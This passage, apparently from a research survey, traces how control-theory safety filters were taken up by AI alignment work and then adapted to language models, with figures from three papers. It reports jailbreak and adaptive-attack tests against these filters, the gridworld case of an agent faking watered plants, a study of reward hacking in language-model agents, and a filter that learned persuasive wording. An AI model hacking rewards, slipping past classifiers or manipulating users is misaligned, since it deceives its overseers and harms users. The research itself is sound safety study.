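The robots in the survey are research machines, such as a drone flown in a fan's wind and a four-legged robot. Ganai and colleagues list humanoid robots in homes and factories as future applications. Safety layers on machines in regular service often resemble the methods in this research, but resemblance alone does not show that they were derived from it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes a robot helicopter whose programmers override its learned policy with a fixed manoeuvre, such as spinning up the propellers, whenever it comes too close to the ground. This resembles a safety filter, but a fixed trigger height doesn't account for speed. Suppose the override starts at 1 m and full thrust can slow a fall by at least 3.5 m/s², the worst case in the earlier quadrotor example. The override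 then saves a helicopter falling at up to 2.6 m/s, but one falling at 4 m/s needs almost 2.3 m to stop and hits the ground. A reachability filter instead uses a takeover height calculated for each speed.

Amodei and colleagues praise researchers who formally verified the collision avoidance system for US aircraft. These researchers studied a question similar to the one in Tomlin's air traffic trial, whether two aircraft can still keep apart. But they belong to a neighbouring school, which proves theorems about systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, and the system they verified does not learn. Amodei and colleagues remark that researchers in this school had so far paid little attention to modern machine learning.

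In road vehicles, the link is Fisac, who writes on his faculty page that the approaches he developed at Waymo to interaction planning, which means anticipating what other drivers will do, still influence how autonomous vehicles share the road. This is his own account, and it doesn't establish that Waymo's cars use a reachability filter. None of these cases documents such a filter in a commercial aircraft, drone or car, so the firm evidence of uptake consists of papers and laboratory robots.

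### What the alignment agendas cite

Research agendas are a good place to check whether a field has taken up a method, because researchers write them to show newcomers what to work on. Four appeared as learning-based control grew. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, was first published in a magazine in 2015 and set out the topics behind an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came next. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, presents small test environments and discusses possible remedies. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, revised and extended the 2016 list.

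| Agenda | Nearest work from control theory | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Adaptive control, verification of robots and other physical systems | Proving that an AI system meets its requirements |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Reachability analysis, H-infinity control, regional verification | Falling back on a cautious policy; exploring within safe bounds |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Textbooks on optimal and robust control | Coping with an environment that differs from training |
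| Hendrycks and colleagues | None in the main text | None |

Russell and colleagues call this part of control theory "highly relevant", but say it faces the same difficulties as other kinds of verification. Designers of AI systems know the environment only in part, and a component that learns is harder to verify than one that stays fixed. Russell and colleagues don't name Lyapunov functions or reachable sets, but both fit their general form for a verification theorem, which is that if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. For the quadrotor, φ is that the disturbance stays within its bound, and ψ is that the quadrotor stays between floor and ceiling.

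A theorem of this form can be true and still fail to protect anyone, because its assumptions may be false, as they were when somebody switched on the fan, or the requirements may be wrong. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its container. It meets the requirement by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up.

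### The agenda that recommended reachability

Amodei and colleagues went further than the other three. In their chapter on distributional change, meaning conditions that differ from those in training, they recommended reachability analysis twice, each time citing a 1999 paper by Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry and the 2005 paper by Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin.

Amodei and colleagues suggest reachability analysis for two purposes. The first is to let a system switch to a cautious policy when it detects unfamiliar inputs, since asking a person may take too long. The second is to write better contracts, which are promises about what a piece of software will do and under which conditions. The contract for most machine learning systems holds only if the world looks exactly like the training data, which is hard to check and rarely true. They correctly describe the reachability approach as optimising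 performance on the condition that a known conservative policy can always reach a safe region.

The section on safe exploration in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contains nearly the whole idea of the safety filter. It proposes letting an agent act freely where it could recover from even its worst action, such as when a quadcopter is far enough from the ground. It relates this idea to H-infinity control, which treats disturbances as an opponent in a game, and to a 2012 paper on regional verification for systems with random disturbances. It also cites the safe exploration papers that Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Krause and Schoellig wrote before their 2017 Lyapunov paper.

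But Amodei and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet combined reachability analysis with methods for detecting when a model has met unfamiliar conditions. Akametalu and colleagues had flown such a combination in 2014, in the quadrotor with the online check. Amodei and colleagues may have been thinking of classifiers and speech recognisers, which take up most of that chapter, and a wrong estimate of vertical acceleration is a narrow case of unfamiliar conditions. Still, the quadrotor was the nearest existing example of what they wanted. Their reference list also omits Gillula and Tomlin's 2012 quadrotor work and Perkins and Barto's 2002 paper. They drew on classical results from control theory but missed at least some of the work that had already joined those results to learning.

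### Water, lava and a missing constraint

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a task in which a robot must cross an island to a goal without touching the water, which would break it. At every step the robot receives its distance to the nearest water cell, c(s), counted in horizontal and vertical steps, and it must keep this number above zero even while learning. Control theorists would call c(s) a safety margin ℓ(x).

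Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, because neither algorithm can use the constraint. The possible remedies they mention include Achiam's constrained policy optimization and a learned "fail-safe" policy that overrides the agent just before a violation. The fail-safe policy has the basic structure of a safety filter, but in the work they cite for it, the override was learned from human interventions, so it was a separate invention.

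The task leaves out the difficulty that reachability analysis addresses. The robot moves one cell at a time and has no momentum, so from any dry cell it can step back to the one it came from, which a car 39 m from the wall cannot do. Every dry cell is therefore in the safe set, and a filter with the map needs to check only one step ahead. A researcher testing ideas on the island would have had no reason to compute a backward reachable set.

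In another task the agent must cross a lava lake by a bridge, which is one cell higher or lower in the test than in training. Both agents failed, with average scores of −72.5 and −78.5, and in some runs they went straight into the lava. Leike and colleagues propose adapting methods from feedback and robust control to reinforcement learning as the "first and most direct approach". They cite two control textbooks and a paper from the Conference on Decision and Control. Their reference list has no title on Lyapunov functions or Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and it does not include the 2017 papers of Berkenkamp and Fisac.

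They end by saying that formal verification had yet to be developed for deep reinforcement learning. That same year, Berkenkamp and colleagues certified a neural-network policy, although only for a pendulum. As in 2016, people in one field described work as missing when people in another had just begun it.

### Silence is not ignorance

Hendrycks and colleagues organise their agenda under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and safe exploration no longer has its own section. The main text mentions neither Lyapunov functions nor reachability, and the references list no work with Akametalu, Berkenkamp, Chow or Fisac as first author.

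Some of its proposals still come close to these methods. A detector that notices an anomaly could trigger a fail-safe policy and alert a person, which is the structure of Fisac's online check. But the proposal doesn't include a calculation of when the fail-safe policy can still help. In the car example, an alarm at 39 m comes too late, however reliable the detector is. Hendrycks and colleagues also want agents to obey constraints and prefer actions that are easy to reverse. The safe set makes a related idea precise, but only for one stated failure, and many irreversible actions don't lead to failure.

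The 2021 agenda leaves out control theory, although Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote it, had published in the field. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which recommends reachability twice, and he and the roboticist Russ Tedrake wrote the 2012 paper on regional verification that the agenda cites. John Schulman also worked on both agendas.

A similar caution applies to *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues. Its abstract names four objectives (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality) and divides the field into training systems to be aligned and gathering evidence that they are. The listed topics include learning from feedback, distribution shift, safety evaluation and governance, but control theory is not listed separately. However, Ji also led the work on Safety-Gymnasium, so he knew constrained reinforcement learning well when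 he came to alignment, though mostly its budget-based branch.

The opposite inference, that alignment researchers used a method because an agenda cited it, would be just as weak. The citation shows only that somebody thought the method promising.

### What safe reinforcement learning took from alignment

Borrowing also went in the other direction. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) opens its chapter on benchmarks with two suites for single agents, AI Safety Gridworlds and Safety Gym. People who also worked on alignment created both. Amodei, who led the 2016 agenda, created Safety Gym with two others.

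Safe reinforcement learning took up only some of the gridworld tasks. The review describes the gridworlds as small boards with an agent in one cell and obstacles in others, which fits the island and the lava lake but not the tasks that interested Leike and colleagues most. In one of these, an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make all of them look watered by putting a bucket over its head. The task has no obstacles or forbidden states, and the agent does exactly what it is rewarded for. Safe reinforcement learning had little use for such a task because it usually assumes that what counts as harm has already been specified.

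Researchers who study language models took up the tomato problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the gridworlds to such models as text. The prompts contain only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but not the objectives, rewards or safety properties, to test how a model behaves when it has to find these out for itself. The prompts therefore lack a definition of failure, which is the first thing a control theorist needs to build a filter.

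Safety Gym had more influence on which methods researchers compared, because later authors who wanted to show progress had to beat its baselines on its metrics. Alignment researchers therefore helped set the standard test for safe reinforcement learning, but that test did not measure what a safety value guarantees.

### People and money

The two literatures are only weakly connected, even though much of both came from Berkeley. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan both sat on the thesis committees of Tomlin's students, and they wrote two early alignment papers with Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is about a robot that has to learn a person's goals while helping to achieve them, and *The Off-Switch Game* is about when a robot would let a person turn it off. The agendas of 2016, 2017 and 2021 all cite both papers.

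Fisac worked in both fields while still at Berkeley, where he wrote a paper on value alignment with Dragan, Sastry and others. Funders have also tried to bring control theorists and alignment researchers together. The US National Science Foundation set up a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supports alignment research and paid for a fellowship held by Hendrycks. Only the resulting papers can show whether the two groups then worked on the same problems.

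The Future of Life Institute's *Jaime Fernandez Fisac* profiles Fisac as a researcher in existential safety. Tegmark, the institute's president, co-wrote the 2015 agenda. In the profile, Fisac explains that his group draws on control and dynamic game theory. He also argues that AI can threaten society long before it reaches human ability, and points to the polarisation that simple recommendation algorithms have already caused.

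Asked in the profile for an example of his work on existential safety, however, he describes "Convince Me" and doesn't mention reachable sets. "Convince Me" tests how well a language model can change someone's beliefs about a set of true and false claims. Early results suggested that even GPT-3, which only imitates text, was worryingly good at arguing for the false ones. The test measures this danger but offers no guarantee against it. At that point, the only contact between the fields was a control theorist interested in AI risk, whose theorems were still applied only to robots.

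His later work brings the two closer. In 2024, he and Bajcsy proposed treating a conversation as a system with states, controls and a failure set. In 2026, he was programme co-chair of the first peer-reviewed conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence. His faculty page lists "human–AI safety" beside safe robot learning. He writes there that neither robots nor generative AI yet have strong assurances, and that "each may contain the key to the other".

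## What happens when the same methods are applied to language models?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the ones that follow. Similarly, each message in a conversation affects what the user does next. A control theorist can therefore treat either process as a system that moves from state to state and has some states to avoid. Bajcsy and Fisac set out the theory for conversations in 2024, and three groups have since built and tested similar approaches.

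*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) learns a safety value that predicts whether an answer will turn offensive. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains barrier functions that push a model away from harmful answers while it writes. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues) trains a filter that replaces a dangerous output with a safer one instead of refusing. Control theorists again brought their own methods to a new field. Bajcsy and Fisac are senior authors on *From Refusal to Recovery*, and Wei Xiao, who co-wrote *Barrier Steering*, had already published on barrier functions for robots.

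The table shows what plays each role from control theory. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text.

| Role | Bajcsy and Fisac | Karnik and Bansal | Tran and colleagues | Pandya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | The AI's internal representation of the conversation | Activations for the latest token at one layer | Activations for the latest token at one layer | Encoded text of recent observations and outputs |
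| Control | The next message or online operation | A change to the activations | A change to the activations | A replacement output |
| Disturbance | The user, who gives the worst allowed reply | None | None | Chance, not a worst case |
| Failure set | Internal states in which the user may have come to harm | Text that a classifier rates as offensive | Activations that trained networks rate as unsafe | A simulated harm, such as a collision |

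The theory includes an adversarial, worst-case disturbance, but the three working systems dropped it, as most of the large reachability learners had done before them.

### A conversation as a game

Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish what people value from what they need. Values belong in the objective, which the AI improves as far as it can. Needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, are constraints, and safety means meeting them at all times.

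The full state of a conversation consists of the state of the world, the user's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal state z. For a chatbot, z could be the encoding of the conversation so far. The AI has direct access only to z, so the analysis uses only z. A world model f predicts the next z from the AI's message, the user's reply and anything else the AI observes.

The user takes the place of the wind. For each z, the designer specifies the set of replies and actions the user might choose. The set can include everything a person could do, or leave out reckless behaviour, such as knowingly doing something harmful. The safety value V(z) then has the same form as for the two aircraft, with the AI as the first player and the user as the second.

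In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. A classifier will not flag this sentence, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. The chatbot should have specified a microwave-safe bowl, just as the car should have braked at 40 m.

How early a filter must act depends on what the designer assumes about the child. If the child does only what the chatbot has just said, "take a bowl" is still safe, because the chatbot can ask in its next message what the bowl is made of. If the child might go straight to the microwave, the filter must act on the first message, because a later one could come too late to prevent the accident. This assumption plays the same role as the bound on how much a wet road can reduce braking.

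A quadrotor's failure set can be defined by its height, but nobody can list every way a conversation can hurt someone. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources for the definition of failure: rules that designers write, common sense a model has learned from its training text, explicit feedback from users (about an allergy, for instance), and needs the AI infers from a user's behaviour. As evidence for the second source, they showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a child whose parents were out made popcorn on an AI's instructions, and asked it whether the child might have come to harm. GPT-4 identified the bowl's material, the trapped steam and the cooking time as possible dangers. Bajcsy and Fisac call this evidence anecdotal. The task was also easier than a filter's, because GPT-4 was answering a direct question about a finished conversation, whereas a filter has to anticipate the harm before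 each message.

### The filter and its theorem

An AI that thought only of safety would be of little use, so Bajcsy and Fisac want to override it as rarely as possible. They take the mechanism from robotics, "[r]ather than reinvent a suitable mechanism for human–AI systems". Their human–AI safety filter has three parts:

- a fallback policy, which tries only to avoid failure and ignores the user's request
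- a monitor, which checks whether the fallback policy could still avoid failure after a proposed action
- an intervention rule, which lets the action through if it passes the check and otherwise substitutes one that does, such as the fallback's own action

Under their theorem, if the AI starts in a state the monitor rates as safe under the fallback policy, z never enters the failure set, whatever the AI then proposes and whatever the user does within the allowed set. The reasoning is the same as for the filter that simulates a fallback before each action.

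As with the car, a poor fallback policy makes the filter more restrictive but no less safe, provided that the monitor correctly predicts where the fallback fails. If a chatbot's only fallback is to decline to answer, the filter would have to step in before the child puts the metal bowl in the microwave, because declining doesn't help after that. If the fallback could say "switch it off now", the filter could wait longer.

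The theorem protects the user only against failures that appear in the AI's internal state. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish the true failure set, in which a person has been harmed, from the inferred one, in which the AI assesses that this may have happened. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot that makes a racist remark may have no sign that it hurt the user, so the theorem can hold even though the user was hurt. Counting doubtful states as failures helps when the AI is uncertain, but not when it is confident and wrong.

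The recursion that Bajcsy and Fisac propose for computing V also does not provide the theorem's guarantee, because it takes the worst case over the user's replies but the average over what the AI observes next. If a message is equally likely to lead to an observation that makes V 3 or one that makes it −1, the average is 1. A monitor built from the recursion would therefore allow the message, although half the time failure could then no longer be ruled out. To guarantee that failure never occurs, as the theorem does, the monitor would have to assume the worst observation too, which would make it more cautious.

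Bajcsy and Fisac don't claim anyone can meet the theorem's conditions exactly. For the foreseeable future, they expect only statistical assurances, which leave room for very rare and very damaging events.

### Predicting how an answer will end

Karnik and Bansal apply reachability analysis to the generation of a single answer. Their state is the activations at the model's 20th layer for the latest token. An exact state would include everything the model has stored about every earlier token, so it would grow with the answer. They also assume that the model always picks the most likely next token, which removes chance from the dynamics, although in ordinary use models often choose at random among likely tokens.

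A classifier that learned to recognise offensive language from about 58 million tweets defines the failure set. It gives each text a probability c of being offensive, and the safety margin is ℓ = 0.5 − c. A smaller network then learns V from the activations, using the discounted recursion of Fisac and colleagues with γ = 0.99. A simpler version learns only to predict whether the finished answer is offensive.

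Karnik and Bansal define V with the best possible control, but the V they compute is the smallest margin the answer will reach without any control. For the car, this would mean calling a state unsafe whenever the current driver will crash, even if braking could still prevent it. So a negative value predicts an offensive answer, but it doesn't show that the answer has become unavoidable, as being in a backward reachable set normally would.

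When the output of the network V falls to a threshold, the filter tries random changes to the language model's activations, up to a fixed size, and applies the one that gives the highest V. The filter doesn't simulate what the model would go on to write, so an error in V affects both when it intervenes and which change it chooses.

They tested the method on five open models with 1.5 to about 20 billion parameters, using training prompts from BeaverTails, a collection covering 14 kinds of harmful content. They compared it with two other methods inspired by control theory. SaP, by Xin Chen, Yarden As and Andreas Krause (who co-advised Berkenkamp), encloses the safe activations in a region with flat sides. RE-Control, by Lingkai Kong and colleagues, learns a value function and adjusts the activations to increase its value.

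On Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98 per cent of the offensive answers, but also 25 per cent of the inoffensive ones. SaP flagged almost everything and RE-Control almost nothing, so neither is a strong baseline. About 14 per cent of the model's answers to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive. At these rates, 1,000 answers would produce roughly 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones. The simpler version flagged only 16 per cent of the inoffensive answers, but it usually raised the alarm later. Karnik and Bansal report that the version with the recursion detects a harmful completion 7 to 10 tokens in advance, on average.

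Steering worked better than SaP and RE-Control. Among prompts that led to offensive answers without steering, between 54 per cent (Falcon-7B) and 85 per cent (Qwen2-1.5B) led to inoffensive answers with it, compared with 12 to 40 per cent for SaP and 17 to 48 per cent for RE-Control. The gain over all prompts was smaller because most answers were already inoffensive. The share of inoffensive answers rose from 90.1 to 95.9 per cent for Llama2-7b and from 98.1 to 98.3 per cent for gpt-oss-20b.

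However, steering by the recursion made the text less sensible. Karnik and Bansal measure coherence by how similar an answer's meaning is to the prompt's. On Ministral-8B, this score was 0.42 with the recursion and about 0.55 with the rival methods. In one of their examples, Llama2-7b would have continued a sentence with a violent scene. After steering, it produced a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", which makes no sense but is inoffensive and counts as a success in the test.

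An answer took 0.8 seconds on Qwen2-1.5B, half as long as with SaP and about a quarter as long as with RE-Control. Karnik and Bansal give no time for the model without steering, so the delay that steering adds is unknown.

The same tweet classifier defines failure, supplies the training signal and scores the results. The figures therefore show that steered answers satisfy the classifier, which would also accept politely worded dangerous advice. Karnik and Bansal reply that their method works with any classifier, and they list misinformation and encouragement of self-harm among the harms it does not yet cover.

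### Pushing activations back into a safe set

Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue had already applied control barrier functions to language models in 2024. In their method, a classifier reads the text and the barrier condition restricts the probabilities of the next token. Tran and colleagues object that this requires optimisation during generation, which can slow the model considerably. They apply the barrier to the activations instead, again at layer 20.

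The training data come from answers that an existing classifier has labelled harmful or harmless. Every token of a harmful answer is labelled "unsafe", including innocent openings such as "Sure, here is". This seemingly crude labelling teaches the networks to recognise an answer that is going to end badly, which is part of what a safety value does. With 320 harmful requests and nine kinds of attack prompt, the procedure yields about 2.75 million labelled examples per model. Four small networks, b₁ to b₄, are trained so that all four are positive on every safe example and at least one is negative on every unsafe example.

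A smooth formula merges the networks into one barrier function:

B(h) = −(1/κ)·ln( Σ exp(−κ·b_k(h)) )

Here h is the list of activations. B is never higher than the lowest of the b_k, so if B is non-negative, all of them are. A larger κ brings B closer to the lowest b_k. If two barriers have the values 0.05 and 0.30, B is 0.05 for κ = 100 but −0.53 for κ = 1, which would make a safe state look unsafe.

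Let u₀ be the change in activations that the model makes on its own between one token and the next. If the new activations are outside the safe set, the filter replaces u₀ with the nearest change u that satisfies the barrier condition of Ames and colleagues, ∇B·u + αB ≥ 0:

u = u₀ + λ∇B, where λ is the larger of 0 and −(∇B·u₀ + αB)/|∇B|²

∇B points in the direction in which B rises fastest. For a single activation with B = h and α = 0.1, if the model moves the activation from 0.2 to −0.6, u₀ is −0.8, and the condition requires u to be at least 0.06. The filter sets the activation to 0.26, and the model continues from there. If the activation had moved from −0.5 to −0.6, the filter would set it to −0.44, which is still unsafe but less so.

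Tran and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a safe state stays safe and any violation shrinks to at most e^−α times its previous size at each step. With α = 0.1, a violation halves within about 7 tokens. With α = 0.01, it can take about 69, which is longer than many answers.

The proof assumes that the activations go wherever the filter pushes them, but the network computes the next activations from the whole text so far, and the theorem puts no limit on how far they can jump. Tran and colleagues reply that they use this approximation only to choose a direction for one step, and that they check the barrier again at every token. They add that similar approximations have worked for diffusion models, which generate images or plans. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means the theorem covers one corrective step and not a whole answer.

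The experiments used prompts written to get past a model's refusals, based on 80 harmful requests that were not in the training data. For a harder test, Tran and colleagues used an attack that adapts to the defended model and that they had kept out of training. The table gives percentages without and with the filter.

| Model | Harmful answers, fixed attacks | Harmful answers, adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | School maths problems solved |
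|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

With SaP, the nearest competing method, between 5 and 24 per cent of answers were harmful under the fixed attacks. The results depended heavily on the choice of attack, and the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma, with large differences between training runs.

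Tran and colleagues say that their filter preserves usefulness. It does on most measures, but Qwen2-1.5B solved only about half as many maths problems with the filter as without it. Even with the weakest steering they tried, the model solved 13 per cent of the problems. Several rival methods that edit the same layer caused the same drop, so the barrier itself may not be the cause.

A steering strength α that works for one model can be too weak or too strong for another. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded on Gemma in 73 per cent of cases, no less often than without a filter. At 0.2, Ministral refused 68 per cent of harmless prompts and solved only 10 per cent of the maths problems. The paper's text gives α = 0.01 for the main results, but the results for three of the four models match the appendix's figures for 0.1.

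With the filter, Qwen2-1.5B took 39.4 seconds to answer a set of test prompts, about 12 per cent longer than the 35.3 seconds it took without the filter. With SaP, it took 102 seconds.

A designer can also train one barrier per type of harm and merge them later. On Qwen2-1.5B, merging 14 barriers for categories such as fraud and hate speech reduced harmful answers from 22.8 to 0.9 per cent, while single barriers left 4.7 per cent on average. However, that experiment used α = 1, a strength at which the same model refused 77 per cent of harmless prompts in the attack experiments. Those experiments used different barriers, so the figure may not transfer, but some of the harmful answers may have disappeared because the model had stopped being helpful.

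### Replacing an output instead of blocking it

Pandya and colleagues define failure by what happens in a simulated world instead of by a classifier. They built their filter, ReGuard, by retraining a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with the discounted recursion. For any situation described in text, ReGuard estimates how close to failure each possible output will eventually lead. This estimate provides both the monitor and the fallback policy. The simulator supplies the margin during training, and afterwards the filter needs only the text.

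Pandya and colleagues' main test is a simulated car that moves at a constant 10 m/s among obstacles. A language model reads a description that includes the distance to the nearest obstacle (26.06 m, for example) and its angle, then chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car can't brake, so refusing to answer won't prevent a collision. They first let each filter steer the car for the whole run.

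| Who steers | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on another language model's judgements of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

A version of the third policy did much better, at 81.9 per cent, when its training signal came from the filter that knew the exact position. The problem was the quality of the judgement, and none of the general-purpose models that Pandya and colleagues tried judged well. A current model with more reasoning might narrow the gap.

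ReGuard's monitor correctly passed 99 per cent of the actions after which its own fallback policy could still save the car, but it caught only 56 per cent of the actions after which the fallback failed. The theorem of Bajcsy and Fisac assumes a monitor that catches all the actions after which the fallback fails.

The next experiment is the only one in the three papers that includes a conventional guardrail, a classifier that flags an output and blocks it. Pandya and colleagues trained a copy of LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail model, to predict whether the next step would cause a collision, and they stopped the simulation whenever it raised an alarm. This gave the lowest failure rate, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail, and a real car can't avoid an accident by ending a simulation. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, even one that drove well on its own,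 because the classifier raised the alarm only when a collision was one step away, much like the controller that lets the car hold its speed until the wall is 2 m ahead.

ReGuard intervened early enough for its fallback policy to work, and it had the highest success rate with each of the three models it protected. Pandya and colleagues trained it only once and used it with models of different sizes, so it was modular like the quadrotor's filter.

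The shopping test shows how an action that looks helpful can make failure unavoidable. A cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the user's budget is $50, and the agent may remove five items before checkout. An unprotected Llama model with 8 billion parameters first removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, but the agent then had only two removals left, and the two cheapest remaining items cost $34.00 and $16.99, or $50.99 together. It was now certain to exceed the budget, and it finished at $118.98. ReGuard kept two items worth $40.94.

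The test had only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded with seven, and GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training. Seven out of eight is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 47 and 99.7 per cent, so the result is weak evidence about reliability. GPT-4o's score also suggests that some tasks don't need a special filter.

In the last test, the AI could only advise a driver, played by another language model. ReGuard learned to phrase the advice, while a separate program told it the correct direction. With its help, an ordinary simulated driver reached the goal in 64 per cent of runs, up from 45 per cent. A driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent improved from 26 to 42 per cent. ReGuard told this driver to steer "RIGHT immediately". This is useful in an emergency, but ReGuard also learned which wording makes a driver obey. Bajcsy and Fisac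 had warned in 2024 that someone could repurpose such methods to manipulate users.

### The gain over a classifier

A plain classifier fails in the driving test because it reacts too late and can only refuse. Training it on later consequences fixes the first problem, and adding a fallback policy fixes the second.

In a chat, the model can usually stop answering, often without harm. Karnik and Bansal use a tweet classifier to define failure, so a program that held back each answer until it was complete and then ran the classifier would catch every answer they count as offensive. Their method gives an earlier warning and a substitute answer but doesn't improve detection. Tran and colleagues compare their filter with retraining, reminders in the prompt and other ways of changing activations, but not with a classifier that blocks harmful answers. They cite recent classifiers that read activations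 efficiently enough for commercial use, and object that these only detect harm and don't steer the model towards a safe answer. Neither paper measures how much a user gains from a steered answer compared with a refusal.

### Which parts of the guarantee survive

The filter's logic applies unchanged to language models because it does not depend on whether the state describes a quadrotor or a conversation. The discounted recursion also applies, since it needs only a sequence of states and a margin. The practical lesson that a filter must act on what an output will lead to holds as well.

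The assumptions behind the theorem are harder to transfer. A quadrotor's failure can be defined by its height, which cameras can measure, but failure in a chat is whatever a trained classifier flags, and an attacker can look for text that the classifier misjudges. Pandya and colleagues avoid this by training on simulated outcomes, but they acknowledge that many tasks lack a reliable simulator. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that the assurances will grow as AI systems become more capable, because more capable models understand harm better. That holds only if a model's ability to recognise harm keeps pace with its ability to cause it. A filter that uses the model's own internal state may also share the model's blind spots.

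Nobody can currently verify the functions learned for language models. The programs that check neural Lyapunov functions handle about eight state variables, while a single layer of Qwen2-1.5B has 1,536 activations. ReGuard's input is a table of 370 by 1,024 numbers. Bajcsy and Fisac point to statistical methods, including Lin and Bansal's random tests, but testing a chatbot this way would need a realistic sample of users. The papers on the three working systems report success rates on test sets instead.

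Users are the part of the problem that least resembles anything in the original theory. Wind has physical limits that an engineer can measure, but a user can type anything and keep trying until something works. If the designer allows for every possible reply, including one from a child who heats a metal bowl despite all warnings, hardly any conversation counts as safe and the filter blocks nearly everything. If the designer rules out reckless or hostile users, the guarantee no longer holds when one appears. Bajcsy and Fisac reply that the designer can adjust the range of replies the filter allows for, and that a language model could help predict which replies are plausible in a given context. They also see an advantage in treating all plausible replies alike, because the filter then accounts for unusual people whom a model of the average user would overlook.

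None of the three working systems has an online check like the quadrotor's to detect when a user behaves in ways the training did not cover. Without one, a positive V in a language model is a useful prediction that the answer or plan will turn out well, and tests are the only evidence of how reliable that prediction is.

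## Why did alignment-focused work rarely build on them?

Some alignment researchers read the control literature and explained in print why they took a different approach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) cites Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin's 2005 paper on reachable sets, Gillula and Tomlin's quadrotor work, and the safety framework of Fisac and colleagues. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) cites the Lyapunov methods of Berkenkamp and Chow. The researchers' stated reasons are better evidence than a research agenda that doesn't mention these methods, and they concern the failure set, the first thing reachability analysis needs.

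### Damage that nobody listed

Both groups study side effects, meaning damage that an agent does because its reward omits it. Suppose a designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room, and the robot breaks a vase that stands on the shortest path. A control theorist would add "the vase is broken" to the failure set, and a filter would then protect the vase, but not the rug or the laptop on the floor unless somebody had listed those too.

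Krakovna and colleagues object that explicit constraints and safe regions tend to fit only one task and take a lot of human work. Turner and colleagues consider the case where the designer has written the wrong reward and can't list the missing constraints either. They write that safe reinforcement learning prevents irrecoverable mistakes during training, but that its agents can still "converge to arbitrarily undesirable policies" if the objective is wrong. They consider their own method compatible with safe reinforcement learning.

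One reply is that catastrophes are easier to specify than values. Bajcsy and Fisac's distinction between needs and values rests on this idea, since a failure set has to describe only the outcomes that must not happen to anyone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that calls for mathematical proofs of AI safety, gives examples that need no theory of human values, such as DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted location or after a set time.

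The reply works when a catastrophe can be identified by physical measurements, but less well for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but then someone has to read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable proxy for harm may agree with human judgement in ordinary cases but diverge from it once a capable system optimises against the proxy.

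### Keeping options open

Krakovna and colleagues avoid the list of forbidden outcomes by measuring how many options an action destroys. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y. With γ = 1, it is the highest probability of ever getting there. After each action they compare the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The penalty, which they call relative reachability, is

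d(s; s′) = the average over all states y of max{ R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 }

and the agent maximises its reward minus β·d, where β sets the weight of the penalty. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, because a robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs.

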